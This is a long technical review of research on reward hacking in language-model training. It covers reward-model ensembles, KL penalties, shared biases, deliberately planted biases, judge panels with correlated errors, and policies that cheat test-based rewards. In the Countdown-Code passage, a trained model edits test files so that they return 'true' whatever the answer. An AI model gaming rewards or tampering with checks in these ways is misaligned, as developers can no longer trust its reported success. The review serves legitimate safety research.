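In *Pessimism's Paradox*, a preprint from June, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that more caution in an early stage of training leads to more reward hacking later. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen policy by direct preference optimisation, in which β also sets how strongly training holds the policy to its reference. They used β values of 0.31, 1.0 and 2.38. They then trained each policy online on school mathematics problems, with the mean score of three small reward models as the reward, and measured true performance as the share of correct answers.

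Sahoo and colleagues measure damage by summing, over the online run, how much more the proxy reward has grown than accuracy, each relative to its starting value. The total was 31, 43 and 146 for the three values of β. Their explanation is that a high β narrows the range of the policy's responses, which makes the reward models disagree more about those responses, and online training then exploits the disagreement.

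The paper's own measurements give this explanation little support. The entropy of the policies, which measures how varied their outputs are, was between 0.81 and 0.82 at every β. For the explanation's first step, the appendix claims to prove that entropy does not rise as β rises, but its derivation shows that entropy does not fall. The paper also concludes that the cautious policies produce text unlike the reward models' training data, but by its own measure their text was slightly closer to those data than the least cautious policy's (a distance of 0.163, against 0.175).

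Disagreement rose with β, but not in proportion to the damage. It rose from 1.80 to 2.03 between the low and middle values, while the damage grew by 12 points, and from 2.03 to 2.09 between the middle and high values, while the damage grew by 103 points.

Another problem is that Sahoo and colleagues varied the online KL penalty along with offline caution, because the penalty's coefficient was proportional to the same β. The most cautious policy therefore trained online under a penalty nearly eight times as strong for the same distance moved, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two stages.

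The result may even come entirely from how damage was measured. For the lowest β, the gap between proxy reward and accuracy reached −3 million. By Sahoo and colleagues' definition, a negative gap means that accuracy has grown faster than the proxy reward, although they interpret it as the proxy overestimating performance. Most likely, the model got no answers right at the first evaluation. Dividing by a starting accuracy of zero, plus the tiny constant that prevents an error, would turn a later accuracy of 36 per cent into about 3 million. Because the measure of damage ignores negative gaps, a run that started at zero accuracy would look harmless if the model later solved any problems, however much it exploited the reward models.

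Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that three values of β in one model family is a small sample. They still report the perfect rank correlation between β and damage as statistically significant, although three values would fall in increasing order by chance one time in six. A better test would hold the online coefficient fixed while varying the offline one, repeat each run with several seeds, and report plain accuracy next to the proxy reward.

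## Errors that every member shares

Neither an ensemble nor a KL penalty corrects an error that all the reward models share. Eisenstein and colleagues found five such errors by examining their policies' outputs after PPO. In each case, training against the mean of five separately pretrained reward models changed the outputs in the same way as training against a single member.

### Five habits that survived

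| Behaviour | In the preference data | After PPO against the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant replies written as lists | About 8% of preferred and of rejected replies | About 50% of replies |
| Length of Reddit summaries | Preferred ones slightly longer | About doubled |
| Text copied from the Reddit post | Preferred ones copy slightly more | About doubled |
| Length of factual news summaries | No comparisons to check | Fell quickly |
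| Numbers in factual news summaries | No comparisons to check | Fell quickly |

Lists were as common among rejected replies as among preferred ones, yet the trained policy used them about six times as often as they appeared in either group. People did slightly prefer longer summaries and summaries that copied more, but even the preferred summaries were much shorter than those the policy wrote after training.

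The factuality reward models were not trained on comparisons, so there are no preferred and rejected summaries to check. It is still easy to see why they give higher scores to summaries that make fewer claims and leave out numbers. Fewer claims can be wrong in such a summary, and leaving out numbers removes some of the claims most likely to be wrong.

The five mistakes may not be separate. Copied text and total length both doubled, so copied text made up about the same share of a summary as before. Eisenstein and colleagues also chose the five by hand and evaluated their policies with automatic judges, so the claim that the changes made the outputs worse is partly their own judgement, and a list, for example, is sometimes the best format.

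The members may also have agreed less about lists than about the other habits. The 50 per cent figure applies to the policy trained on the ensemble's mean and to policies trained on three of the five members. If the other two members favoured lists less, taking the minimum score might have reduced the policy's use of lists, but Eisenstein and colleagues plotted these habits only for the mean.

In the run with the weakest KL penalty (β = 0.01), the summaries doubled in length. The main evaluator, a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, scored that run higher than any run with a stronger penalty. Its scores cannot show whether the longer summaries were better or whether the evaluator had learned the same preference for length as the ensemble.

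### Why disagreement stays low

Suppose two answers are equal except that one has an extra sentence, and annotators choose the longer one 55 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the extra sentence then adds log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20 points, to the reward. If the reward models learn to add the same amount for every further sentence, an answer with ten extra sentences scores 2 points higher. The models would predict that people prefer it 88 per cent of the time, although nobody has compared answers that differ so much in length.

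How much the members disagree about this bonus depends on the number of comparisons M. The standard error of the value per sentence is about

1/√(M × 0.55 × 0.45)

and members trained on separate resamples of the data would differ by about that much. The table shows what this means for the answer with ten extra sentences.

| Comparisons | Mean bonus | Standard deviation across members | Mean minus standard deviation |
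|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 20,000 | 2.0 | 0.14 | 1.9 |

With 200 comparisons, the members disagree enough for the penalty to remove most of the bonus. With 20,000, they agree almost perfectly and the bonus remains. Members that differ only in their random seed would agree even more closely. Disagreement between members reflects how precisely the comparisons determine the value of an extra sentence, but not whether the tenth extra sentence is worth as much as the first.

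Eisenstein and colleagues give a similar explanation for the reward hacking that persists with ensembles. Ensembles can estimate uncertainty well for responses that are hard to tell apart, but they underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong way. The researchers expect the same weakness in other methods that do not measure distance from the data, including dropout.

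The example explains the lists less well, because the preference data show no overall preference for them. Perhaps the reward models learned to reward something that often goes with lists, such as covering several points. It may also be that replies with lists were preferred to otherwise similar replies without them, but lists were more common in replies with other faults, so the two effects cancelled out overall. Eisenstein and colleagues did not test either explanation.

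### Too few labels and wrong labels

An ensemble can expose errors caused by too few comparisons, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind reduces them. But if annotators choose the longer answer because it looks thorough, even when the extra sentence is padding, every member learns that padding is worth 0.20 points. More labels from the same annotators would not correct this labelling error, and comparing the members' scores can't reveal it.

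Bad extrapolation can produce the same scores as annotator bias, but it has a different remedy. Suppose the annotators are right that one extra sentence helps, and the reward models are wrong only in rewarding the next nine. New comparisons of very long answers would correct that mistake, whereas new labels from biased annotators would repeat the bias. The purpose of collecting labels in repeated rounds is to correct such extrapolation errors.

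### A bias that arrives with quality

Reward models can also learn a shared error from entirely correct labels. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer prompts containing the words "can you" in one of two ways. About half the time, the model gave a helpful, safe answer that kept mentioning AI for no good reason. Otherwise it gave a poor and often harmful answer that didn't mention AI.

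GPT-4.1 then ranked four of the model's responses to each of 5,120 prompts, and the best and worst became a training pair. In 41.21 per cent of the pairs, only the preferred response mentioned AI, while only the rejected response did in 0.12 per cent. When 20 people chose the best and worst responses to 1,000 of these prompts, the figures were similar, at 36.05 and 1.31 per cent.

Given two versions of an answer with similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the keyword 79.4 per cent of the time. But a comparison records only which response won, not why, and the reward model trained on these rankings scored the version with the keyword higher in 76.9 per cent of such pairs.

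Under PPO, the share of responses that mentioned AI rose from 19 to 100 per cent. Under best-of-n, it rose from 20 per cent at n = 1 to 60 per cent at n = 16. Best-of-n also amplified nine other planted biases, including promotion of Tesla and Nike, sexist claims and talk of self-preservation.

Hahm and colleagues then tried three reward models designed to resist reward hacking. WARM averages the parameters of several reward models. InfoRM limits how much irrelevant information the reward model's internal representation can carry. RRM adds training pairs in which a good answer to a different prompt is the losing response, so that features unrelated to the prompt predict the winner less well.

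| Reward model | Prefers the version with the keyword | Highest share of responses with the keyword under PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.9% | 100% |
| WARM | 96.8% | 100% |
| InfoRM | 87.0% | 59% |
| RRM | 62.6% | 67% |

The bias reached 100 per cent in the policy trained against WARM, sooner than it approached its highest values in the policies trained against InfoRM and RRM. GPT-4.1 preferred the WARM policy's responses to the starting policy's more than 90 per cent of the time, compared with at most 64 per cent for InfoRM and 70 per cent for RRM. InfoRM and RRM therefore limited the bias but also prevented much of the improvement. In best-of-n sampling, the bias rose almost identically with all three methods.

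WARM favoured responses containing the keyword more consistently than the ordinary reward model did, probably because it averages its members' weights. The keyword raised scores by about the same amount in both models, 0.64 points for WARM and 0.61 for the ordinary model. But WARM's scores varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.97 against 1.68, so the keyword determined which response scored higher in more of the pairs. Averaging the weights seems to have removed errors specific to individual members, which had partly hidden the error they shared. Averaging the scores of a conventional ensemble would probably have the same effect, though Hahm and colleagues did not test one.

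Not all of the amplification came from errors in the reward. Hahm and colleagues also ran best-of-n with four independent reward models that preferred versions without the keyword, and the keyword still spread. The policy's answers with the keyword were better than its other answers, so even a perfect judge of quality would usually have picked them.

To isolate the reward model's contribution, they trained two ordinary policies, without the planted behaviour, against reward models fitted to the biased comparisons. By the checkpoint with the highest win rate, the keyword rate had risen from 10.0 to 21.4 per cent in one policy and from 11.0 to 15.0 per cent in the other. This effect is real but much smaller. The main PPO experiments also used a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.001), which did little to constrain the policy.

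Hahm and colleagues planted the bias deliberately and leave open whether ordinary training produces anything like it. However, a small amount of contaminated data may be enough to cause amplification. In best-of-n, amplification appeared once 5 per cent of an otherwise ordinary dataset consisted of pairs in which only the preferred response was biased. Five rounds of fresh labels eventually slowed the spread of the keyword, but quality also improved more slowly.

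### Measuring unfamiliarity directly

If members agree far from the data, the developer can penalise distance instead of disagreement. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses from the policy. The predictions get worse on unfamiliar text, so the squared prediction error can serve as the penalty:

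r(x,y) − λ·‖P(x,y) − T(x,y)‖²

Here T(x,y) denotes the reward model's features and P(x,y) denotes the prediction. The idea reverses a technique that rewards reinforcement-learning agents for finding states they cannot yet predict.

Yu and colleagues tested the penalty in best-of-n sampling with a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy. They trained the prediction network only on responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at n = 512.

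| Test | Reward alone | Penalty alone | Reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard, mixed reasoning | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the reward alone peaked at 79.3 per cent before over-optimisation set in, while the combination peaked at 82.6 per cent and then lost only 1.5 points. But the penalty alone did nearly as well as the combination on GSM8K and better on the other two tests, even though it does not measure quality and only picks the most typical response. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from relying less on a poor reward model, and the results are weaker evidence of how the penalty would work with a good one.

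Networks that predicted the features more accurately were, if anything, worse detectors. In one comparison, the most accurate networks also predicted the features of unfamiliar text well, and they gave lower final accuracy. Predicting the features of a randomly initialised network, as the original technique does, also worked less well. Developers therefore can't judge the detector by its training error alone and have to test it on actual choices between responses.

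These were all reasoning tasks with checkable answers, and Yu and colleagues did not train a policy against the penalised reward. The penalty also depends on what the policy already writes. It should catch a summary far longer than usual, but Hahm and colleagues' policy mentioned AI in a large share of its responses from the start, so the keyword would not have been unusual.

A developer could subtract this distance penalty from an ensemble's reward as well as from a single model's. The ensemble would lower the scores of familiar-looking responses that its members disagree on, and the penalty would lower the scores of strange responses that they agree on. Yu and colleagues consider ensembles too computationally demanding, and their main comparisons use single reward models.

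### Finding exploits and retraining

A developer can also search for responses that the reward model wrongly scores highly and add them to its training data. Adv-RM, the method in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), searches for responses that one reward model scores above an ordinary supervised response but that a second scores very differently. It then adds about 1,000 of these to the preference data, each paired with the supervised response and labelled as rejected, and trains a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded.

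Adv-RM searches for responses on which two reward models disagree, so it tends to miss responses that fool both. It mainly corrects errors that a second reward model could already have exposed. This is still useful because the developer can then run PPO with one corrected model instead of two. Success shows only that this search no longer finds exploits. The method also assumes, without having anyone check, that each uncertain response is worse than the supervised model's response.

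A larger ensemble could guide the same search, and all its members could then train on the results. But training every member on the same new examples, with the same assumed labels, could make them more alike. If some of those labels are wrong, the members will share the new mistakes.

### Editing the reward head

Developers who already know what an exploit looks like may not need to retrain. The HARVE method (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) changes only the reward head. It needs pairs of responses, one good and one "hacked" with a known fault, such as unsupported authority or missing caveats.

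A linear reward head with weights w gives the score w·h, where h is the model's final internal state. For each kind of fault, HARVE takes the pairs in which the reward model wrongly prefers the hacked response, and averages the difference in h between the two responses. This gives a direction v that the reward model mistakenly rewards. If P projects onto the space spanned by all such directions, the edited weights are

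w_new = w − α·P·w

and so w_new·v = (1 − α)·w·v. At α = 1 the reward model ignores those directions, and above 1 it penalises them. Liu and colleagues selected values between 1.1 and 2.5 for the eight open reward models they tested, so every edited model penalised features that it had previously rewarded.

Liu and colleagues report that the share of pairs ranked correctly rose by 21.1 percentage points on the kinds of fault they targeted, 13.7 points more than the better of two fine-tuning methods achieved. However, the average gain across the eight models in their table is 24 points. They also claim that performance on the other kinds of fault improved for all eight, but the table shows small falls for three.

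The method can only remove faults for which someone has already collected examples. Liu and colleagues also did not use the edited models in best-of-n or RLHF, where a policy could find exploits that the edit does not cover. They tested whether the models ranked prepared pairs correctly, which is much easier.

An ensemble could use HARVE if the developer edited each member separately, which takes little extra work once the pairs exist. The results before editing suggest that some faults are less widely shared than others. On one type of unsupported authority, the share of pairs ranked correctly ranged from 34 to 98 per cent across the eight models, so an ensemble of different models might help. On one type of broken reasoning, the range was only 46 to 79 per cent, and no model did well. These averages suggest where a developer should look first for shared errors, but they do not show whether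 the models failed on the same pairs.

### Penalties written during training

If another language model can spot exploits as they appear, nobody has to collect the examples beforehand. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) call their version Dynalize in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent responses with their reward scores, looks for undesirable patterns that the reward model seems to favour, and can add one written penalty to a list. A smaller model checks every response against the current list, and each penalty that applies subtracts half a point from the reward.

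Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen policy on clinical counselling and on creative writing, for 200 steps each. They measured quality with MindEval, a benchmark of mental-health conversations, and with EQ-Bench's creative-writing test.

| Task and reward | Best score | Average late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 |
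| Writing, reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Writing, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 |

The policies trained with penalties ended with lower reward-model scores but better benchmark scores. Their benchmark scores still fell slightly from their peak, so the penalties reduced over-optimisation but may not have eliminated it.

The habits that the penalties targeted are much like those that Eisenstein and colleagues reported. With the reward model alone, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 per cent, and almost all the stories eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. With penalties, "Okay" spread just as fast until the list included a penalty specifically for it, so the method responds to a habit only after it has become visible.

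Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the behaviours Dynalize had found. This did not prevent reward hacking, which is a reason for caution about Adv-RM's two successful rounds. A policy can find new exploits after retraining, even if a repeated search for the old kind finds nothing.

In Dynalize, the language model that writes the penalties can only describe faults it detects, and it may miss a confident factual error as easily as the reward model does. The policy could also learn to exploit the smaller model that applies the penalties. Because language models supplied both the penalties and the benchmark judgements, the two may share some preferences.

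Dynalize would be easy to combine with an ensemble, because the ensemble's combined score could replace the reward model's score without any other change. The penalties would help with problems that an ensemble of ordinary reward models cannot detect, since each member scores one response at a time. For example, a single reply that begins with "Okay" is harmless, and the problem is visible only when many replies are examined together.

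## Panels of language-model judges

A developer can prompt a general-purpose language model to grade each response, and train the policy on the grade, instead of using a reward model trained on comparisons. A panel is several such judges grading the same response, where each judge is a language model together with its prompt. The language models can come from companies that used different preference data, whereas the reward models in most of the ensembles above learned from a single set of comparisons. But the judges usually share their instructions, and probably much of their pretraining text.

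### From a rubric to a reward

Judges often grade against a rubric, which is a list of criteria for one prompt. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give each criterion k a weight w_k, positive for a merit and negative for a fault. The judge sets g_k to 1 if the criterion holds for the response and to 0 if it does not. The reward is

R = [Σ_merits w_k·g_k + Σ_faults |w_k|·(1 − g_k)] / Σ |w_k|

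Suppose the rubric for a medical question assigns 5 points to naming a drug interaction, 3 to saying when to seek urgent help, and −2 to recommending a dose without asking the patient's age. A response that names the interaction, omits the advice on urgent help and recommends no dose earns (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7. If the judge mistakenly credits the missing advice because the response mentions doctors, the reward is 1.

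When judges make yes-or-no decisions, the combining rules become voting rules. Averaging the judges' rewards credits each merit in proportion to its votes. Taking the median of the decisions is a majority vote, and taking the minimum requires unanimity. For a fault, the cautious rule is to deduct the points if even one judge finds it. The result also depends on whether the panel combines decisions or total rewards. If a rubric has two equally weighted merits, and one judge credits only the first while another credits only the second, each judge's total reward is 0.5. The minimum of the totals is therefore 0.5, whereas requiring unanimity on each merit gives 0.

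Numerical grades from different judges need a common scale before they are combined. The judges in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) grade responses from 0 to 10 for signs of reward hacking. They use different parts of that range, so the study calibrates each judge separately for each training environment. Afrin and Shihab warn that adding grades is not made meaningful by converting them to ranks. They suggest using separate data to learn a non-decreasing map from each judge's grades to a shared measure of quality. For example, if answers graded 6 by one judge and answers graded 8 by another are both correct 70 per cent of the time, both grades become 0.7. Like any rescaling over a whole dataset, this does not remove prompt-level offsets.

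### Mistakes shared across developers

Drawing judges from several developers helps only if their mistakes differ. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the multiple-choice answers of 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 60 per cent on HELM, compared with 13 and 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when their developers and architectures differed.

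The link with accuracy may be partly an artefact of errors in the answer key. When the key is wrong, models that answer correctly count as sharing a mistake, and such questions make up a larger share of an accurate model's apparent errors.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend using a measure that corrects for accuracy:

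κ = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is how often two models agree, calculated from the probabilities they give each option, and c_exp is how often independent models with the same accuracies would agree. Two models that are each right on 80 per cent of four-option questions would agree 65 per cent of the time by chance. If they agree 80 per cent of the time, κ is 0.42.

Goel and colleagues also had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. The correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84, and after controlling for accuracy it was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One Qwen judge marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice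 version. In reinforcement learning, the judges mark the policy's answers, so a panel of models that resemble the policy would tend to mark its mistakes as correct.

Kohli measured the effective number of votes in a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In three of the four tests, the models answered questions about how short texts relate to each other, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators. In the fourth test, RewardBench, the models chose the better of two responses.

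| Test | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The best single judge is a demanding baseline because identifying it requires labelled examples. On MNLI the nine judges averaged 67.5 per cent accuracy, so the panel was 4.5 points better than a randomly chosen judge would be on average. But a majority vote of independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94 per cent.

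Choosing judges from different families did little to reduce the correlation between their errors. On MNLI, this correlation was about 0.44 for two judges from the same family and 0.39 for two from different families, and the three most similar pairs were all from different families. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. When all nine judges agreed, and a penalty for disagreement would therefore have no effect, they were still wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02 per cent of such items.

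Noise in the human labels could inflate these correlations, but it does not seem to be the main cause. On items where at least 80 per cent of annotators agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. These are all classification tasks, so the correlations may differ for long responses, particularly ones that a policy has optimised.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Luck probably accounts for part of this, because an unlikely event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction. But human forecasters face the same luck, and the paper cites earlier work that found correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 between their errors.

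### How the gap grows with search

Static tests do not show what happens when an optimiser searches for high scores. Afrin and Shihab studied such a search on a very small scale in their preprint. The scorers they call judges are reward models of up to 7 billion parameters, so the results apply to prompted judges only by analogy.

In one test, a 360-million-parameter model generated up to 32 responses to each of 120 prompts, and a separate reward model's scores stood in for true quality. The table shows the largest error in the panel's mean score among the n responses, averaged over prompts. On average, the panel cannot overrate the response it selects by more than this amount.

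| Responses (n) | One reward model | Two reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 32 | 1.16 | 1.02 |

Except in the smallest search, the second reward model reduced the largest error by only about a tenth. The errors stayed below the theoretical bound for best-of-n, but for one reward model they rose from 24 to 53 per cent of it. Some rise is expected, because the bound is looser for small searches. Searches of 32 responses are too small to show how the gap would grow with the thousands of responses per search that Coste and colleagues used.

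A broader test on 200 prompts used the panel of four reward models from three families that was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. At n = 32, a single reward model overrated its chosen response by 1.19 points with one of the two small generators and 1.27 with the other. The panel reduced these errors to 0.80 and 0.69, respectively. The quality lost by missing the best response fell much less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. Part of the improvement may be due to which models were included rather than how many.

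The choice of outside measure strongly affected the results. Afrin and Shihab compared two separate reward models as measures of quality and found that the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On the open-ended prompts, the average quality lost was 4.0 points by one measure and 7.3 by the other. Checking against exact answers avoids this problem, but with 80 pairs of mathematics answers, the bound on the error was no tighter than the range of possible scores. Afrin and Shihab estimate that a useful bound would take about 100,000 pairs.

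They do not report how well disagreement predicted the gap between the panel's score and quality measured outside the panel, although they recommend that future studies plot one against the other. The nearest evidence is a pilot in which they used direct preference optimisation to train policies either on the prompts where the reward models disagreed most or on random prompts. The policies trained on high-disagreement prompts scored 0.023 points higher with a separate judge, but with three seeds the 95 per cent interval ran from −0.023 to 0.069, so the pilot does not establish whether selecting prompts by disagreement helps.

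### Training a policy against a judge

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy on medical and scientific questions, with one judge supplying the rubric reward. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results. Every 25 training iterations, the researchers calculated what share of the training judge's newly credited criteria all three panel members rejected, weighting each criterion by importance.

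| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker judge, the reward kept rising while the panel's assessment levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end. Switching to a stronger single judge therefore prevented most of the exploitation, and a developer who can afford a panel should compare the two approaches.

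The panel was used only to evaluate these policies, not to train them. A reward that required approval from at least one panel member would have withheld the credits counted in the table, but training against the panel would have favoured responses that fool all three members. Both training judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, although the weaker one made about seven times as many. They credited a criterion with several parts when only some were present, treated unstated content as stated, or accepted text that was only on the right topic. Judges that share these tendencies don't necessarily fail on the same responses, but optimisation could exploit the tendencies to fool several judges at once.

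Panel members that grade with the same rubric share its errors. Even when the policy was trained with the stronger judge, judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges without it preferred the original model. The trained policy's responses were more complete, which the rubric rewarded, but less accurate, concise and relevant. A developer could ask some panel members to grade without the rubric, though Mahmoud and colleagues used such judges only for evaluation.

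*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) also trained policies against one judge at a time. Training against judges that graded without first reasoning led to severe reward hacking. When the policy was trained against small Qwen judges that did reason, its score from a larger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, also rose, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The policy may have learned to write better responses, or it may have found something that both judges overrate, and the two scores are not enough to tell which.

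*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes a result by Zhou (2026) that makes the second possibility serious. Zhou trained Qwen policies on school mathematics problems, using a judge that had no reference answers. The judge passed a growing share of the solutions while their accuracy stayed flat, and judges from other model families also passed the wrong solutions. A panel of those judges would probably have given the policies much the same reward.

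### When tests supply the reward

Much current training on mathematics and code rewards a policy for matching an exact answer or passing a set of tests. The policy can then earn reward by exploiting the checker, and an ensemble of learned scorers helps only if at least one of them detects the exploit.

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built a task that shows the problem. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target, but can also edit the files that define and test the problem. Training rewards passing the tests, while the researchers separately check the arithmetic. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, two learned to cheat. Most of the others cheated only when the researchers fine-tuned them before reinforcement learning, using about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, 1.2 per cent of which involved cheating. After that, one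 7-billion-parameter Qwen model cheated on 96 per cent of problems, nearly always by making the test return "true" whatever the answer.

Running the altered test five times would give the same wrong result each time. Suppose instead that a developer uses five different scorers, each giving 0 or 1, and only one compares the test file with the original. A cheating solution then earns 0.8 under the mean, 1 under the median and 0 under the minimum. The scorer that gives 0 is right here, so the developer should give it a veto instead of one vote in five. A simpler remedy for this particular exploit is to run the original test on the original problem.

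Language-model judges can detect some exploits of this kind. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents the chance to hard-code test answers or edit the test files. A language-model judge was highly effective at detecting clear cases, and held-out tests added very little. But cheating is easier to detect in existing agents than in a policy trained against the same judge, which could learn to cheat in ways the judge misses.

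Reward hacking remains common in some released models. In December 2026 the safety company Gray Swan launched a tracker that measures it over 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which draws on TechCrunch's reporting, gives rates of 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The tracker tests finished models, not ensembles, so these differences are not evidence for or against training with several reward models or judges.
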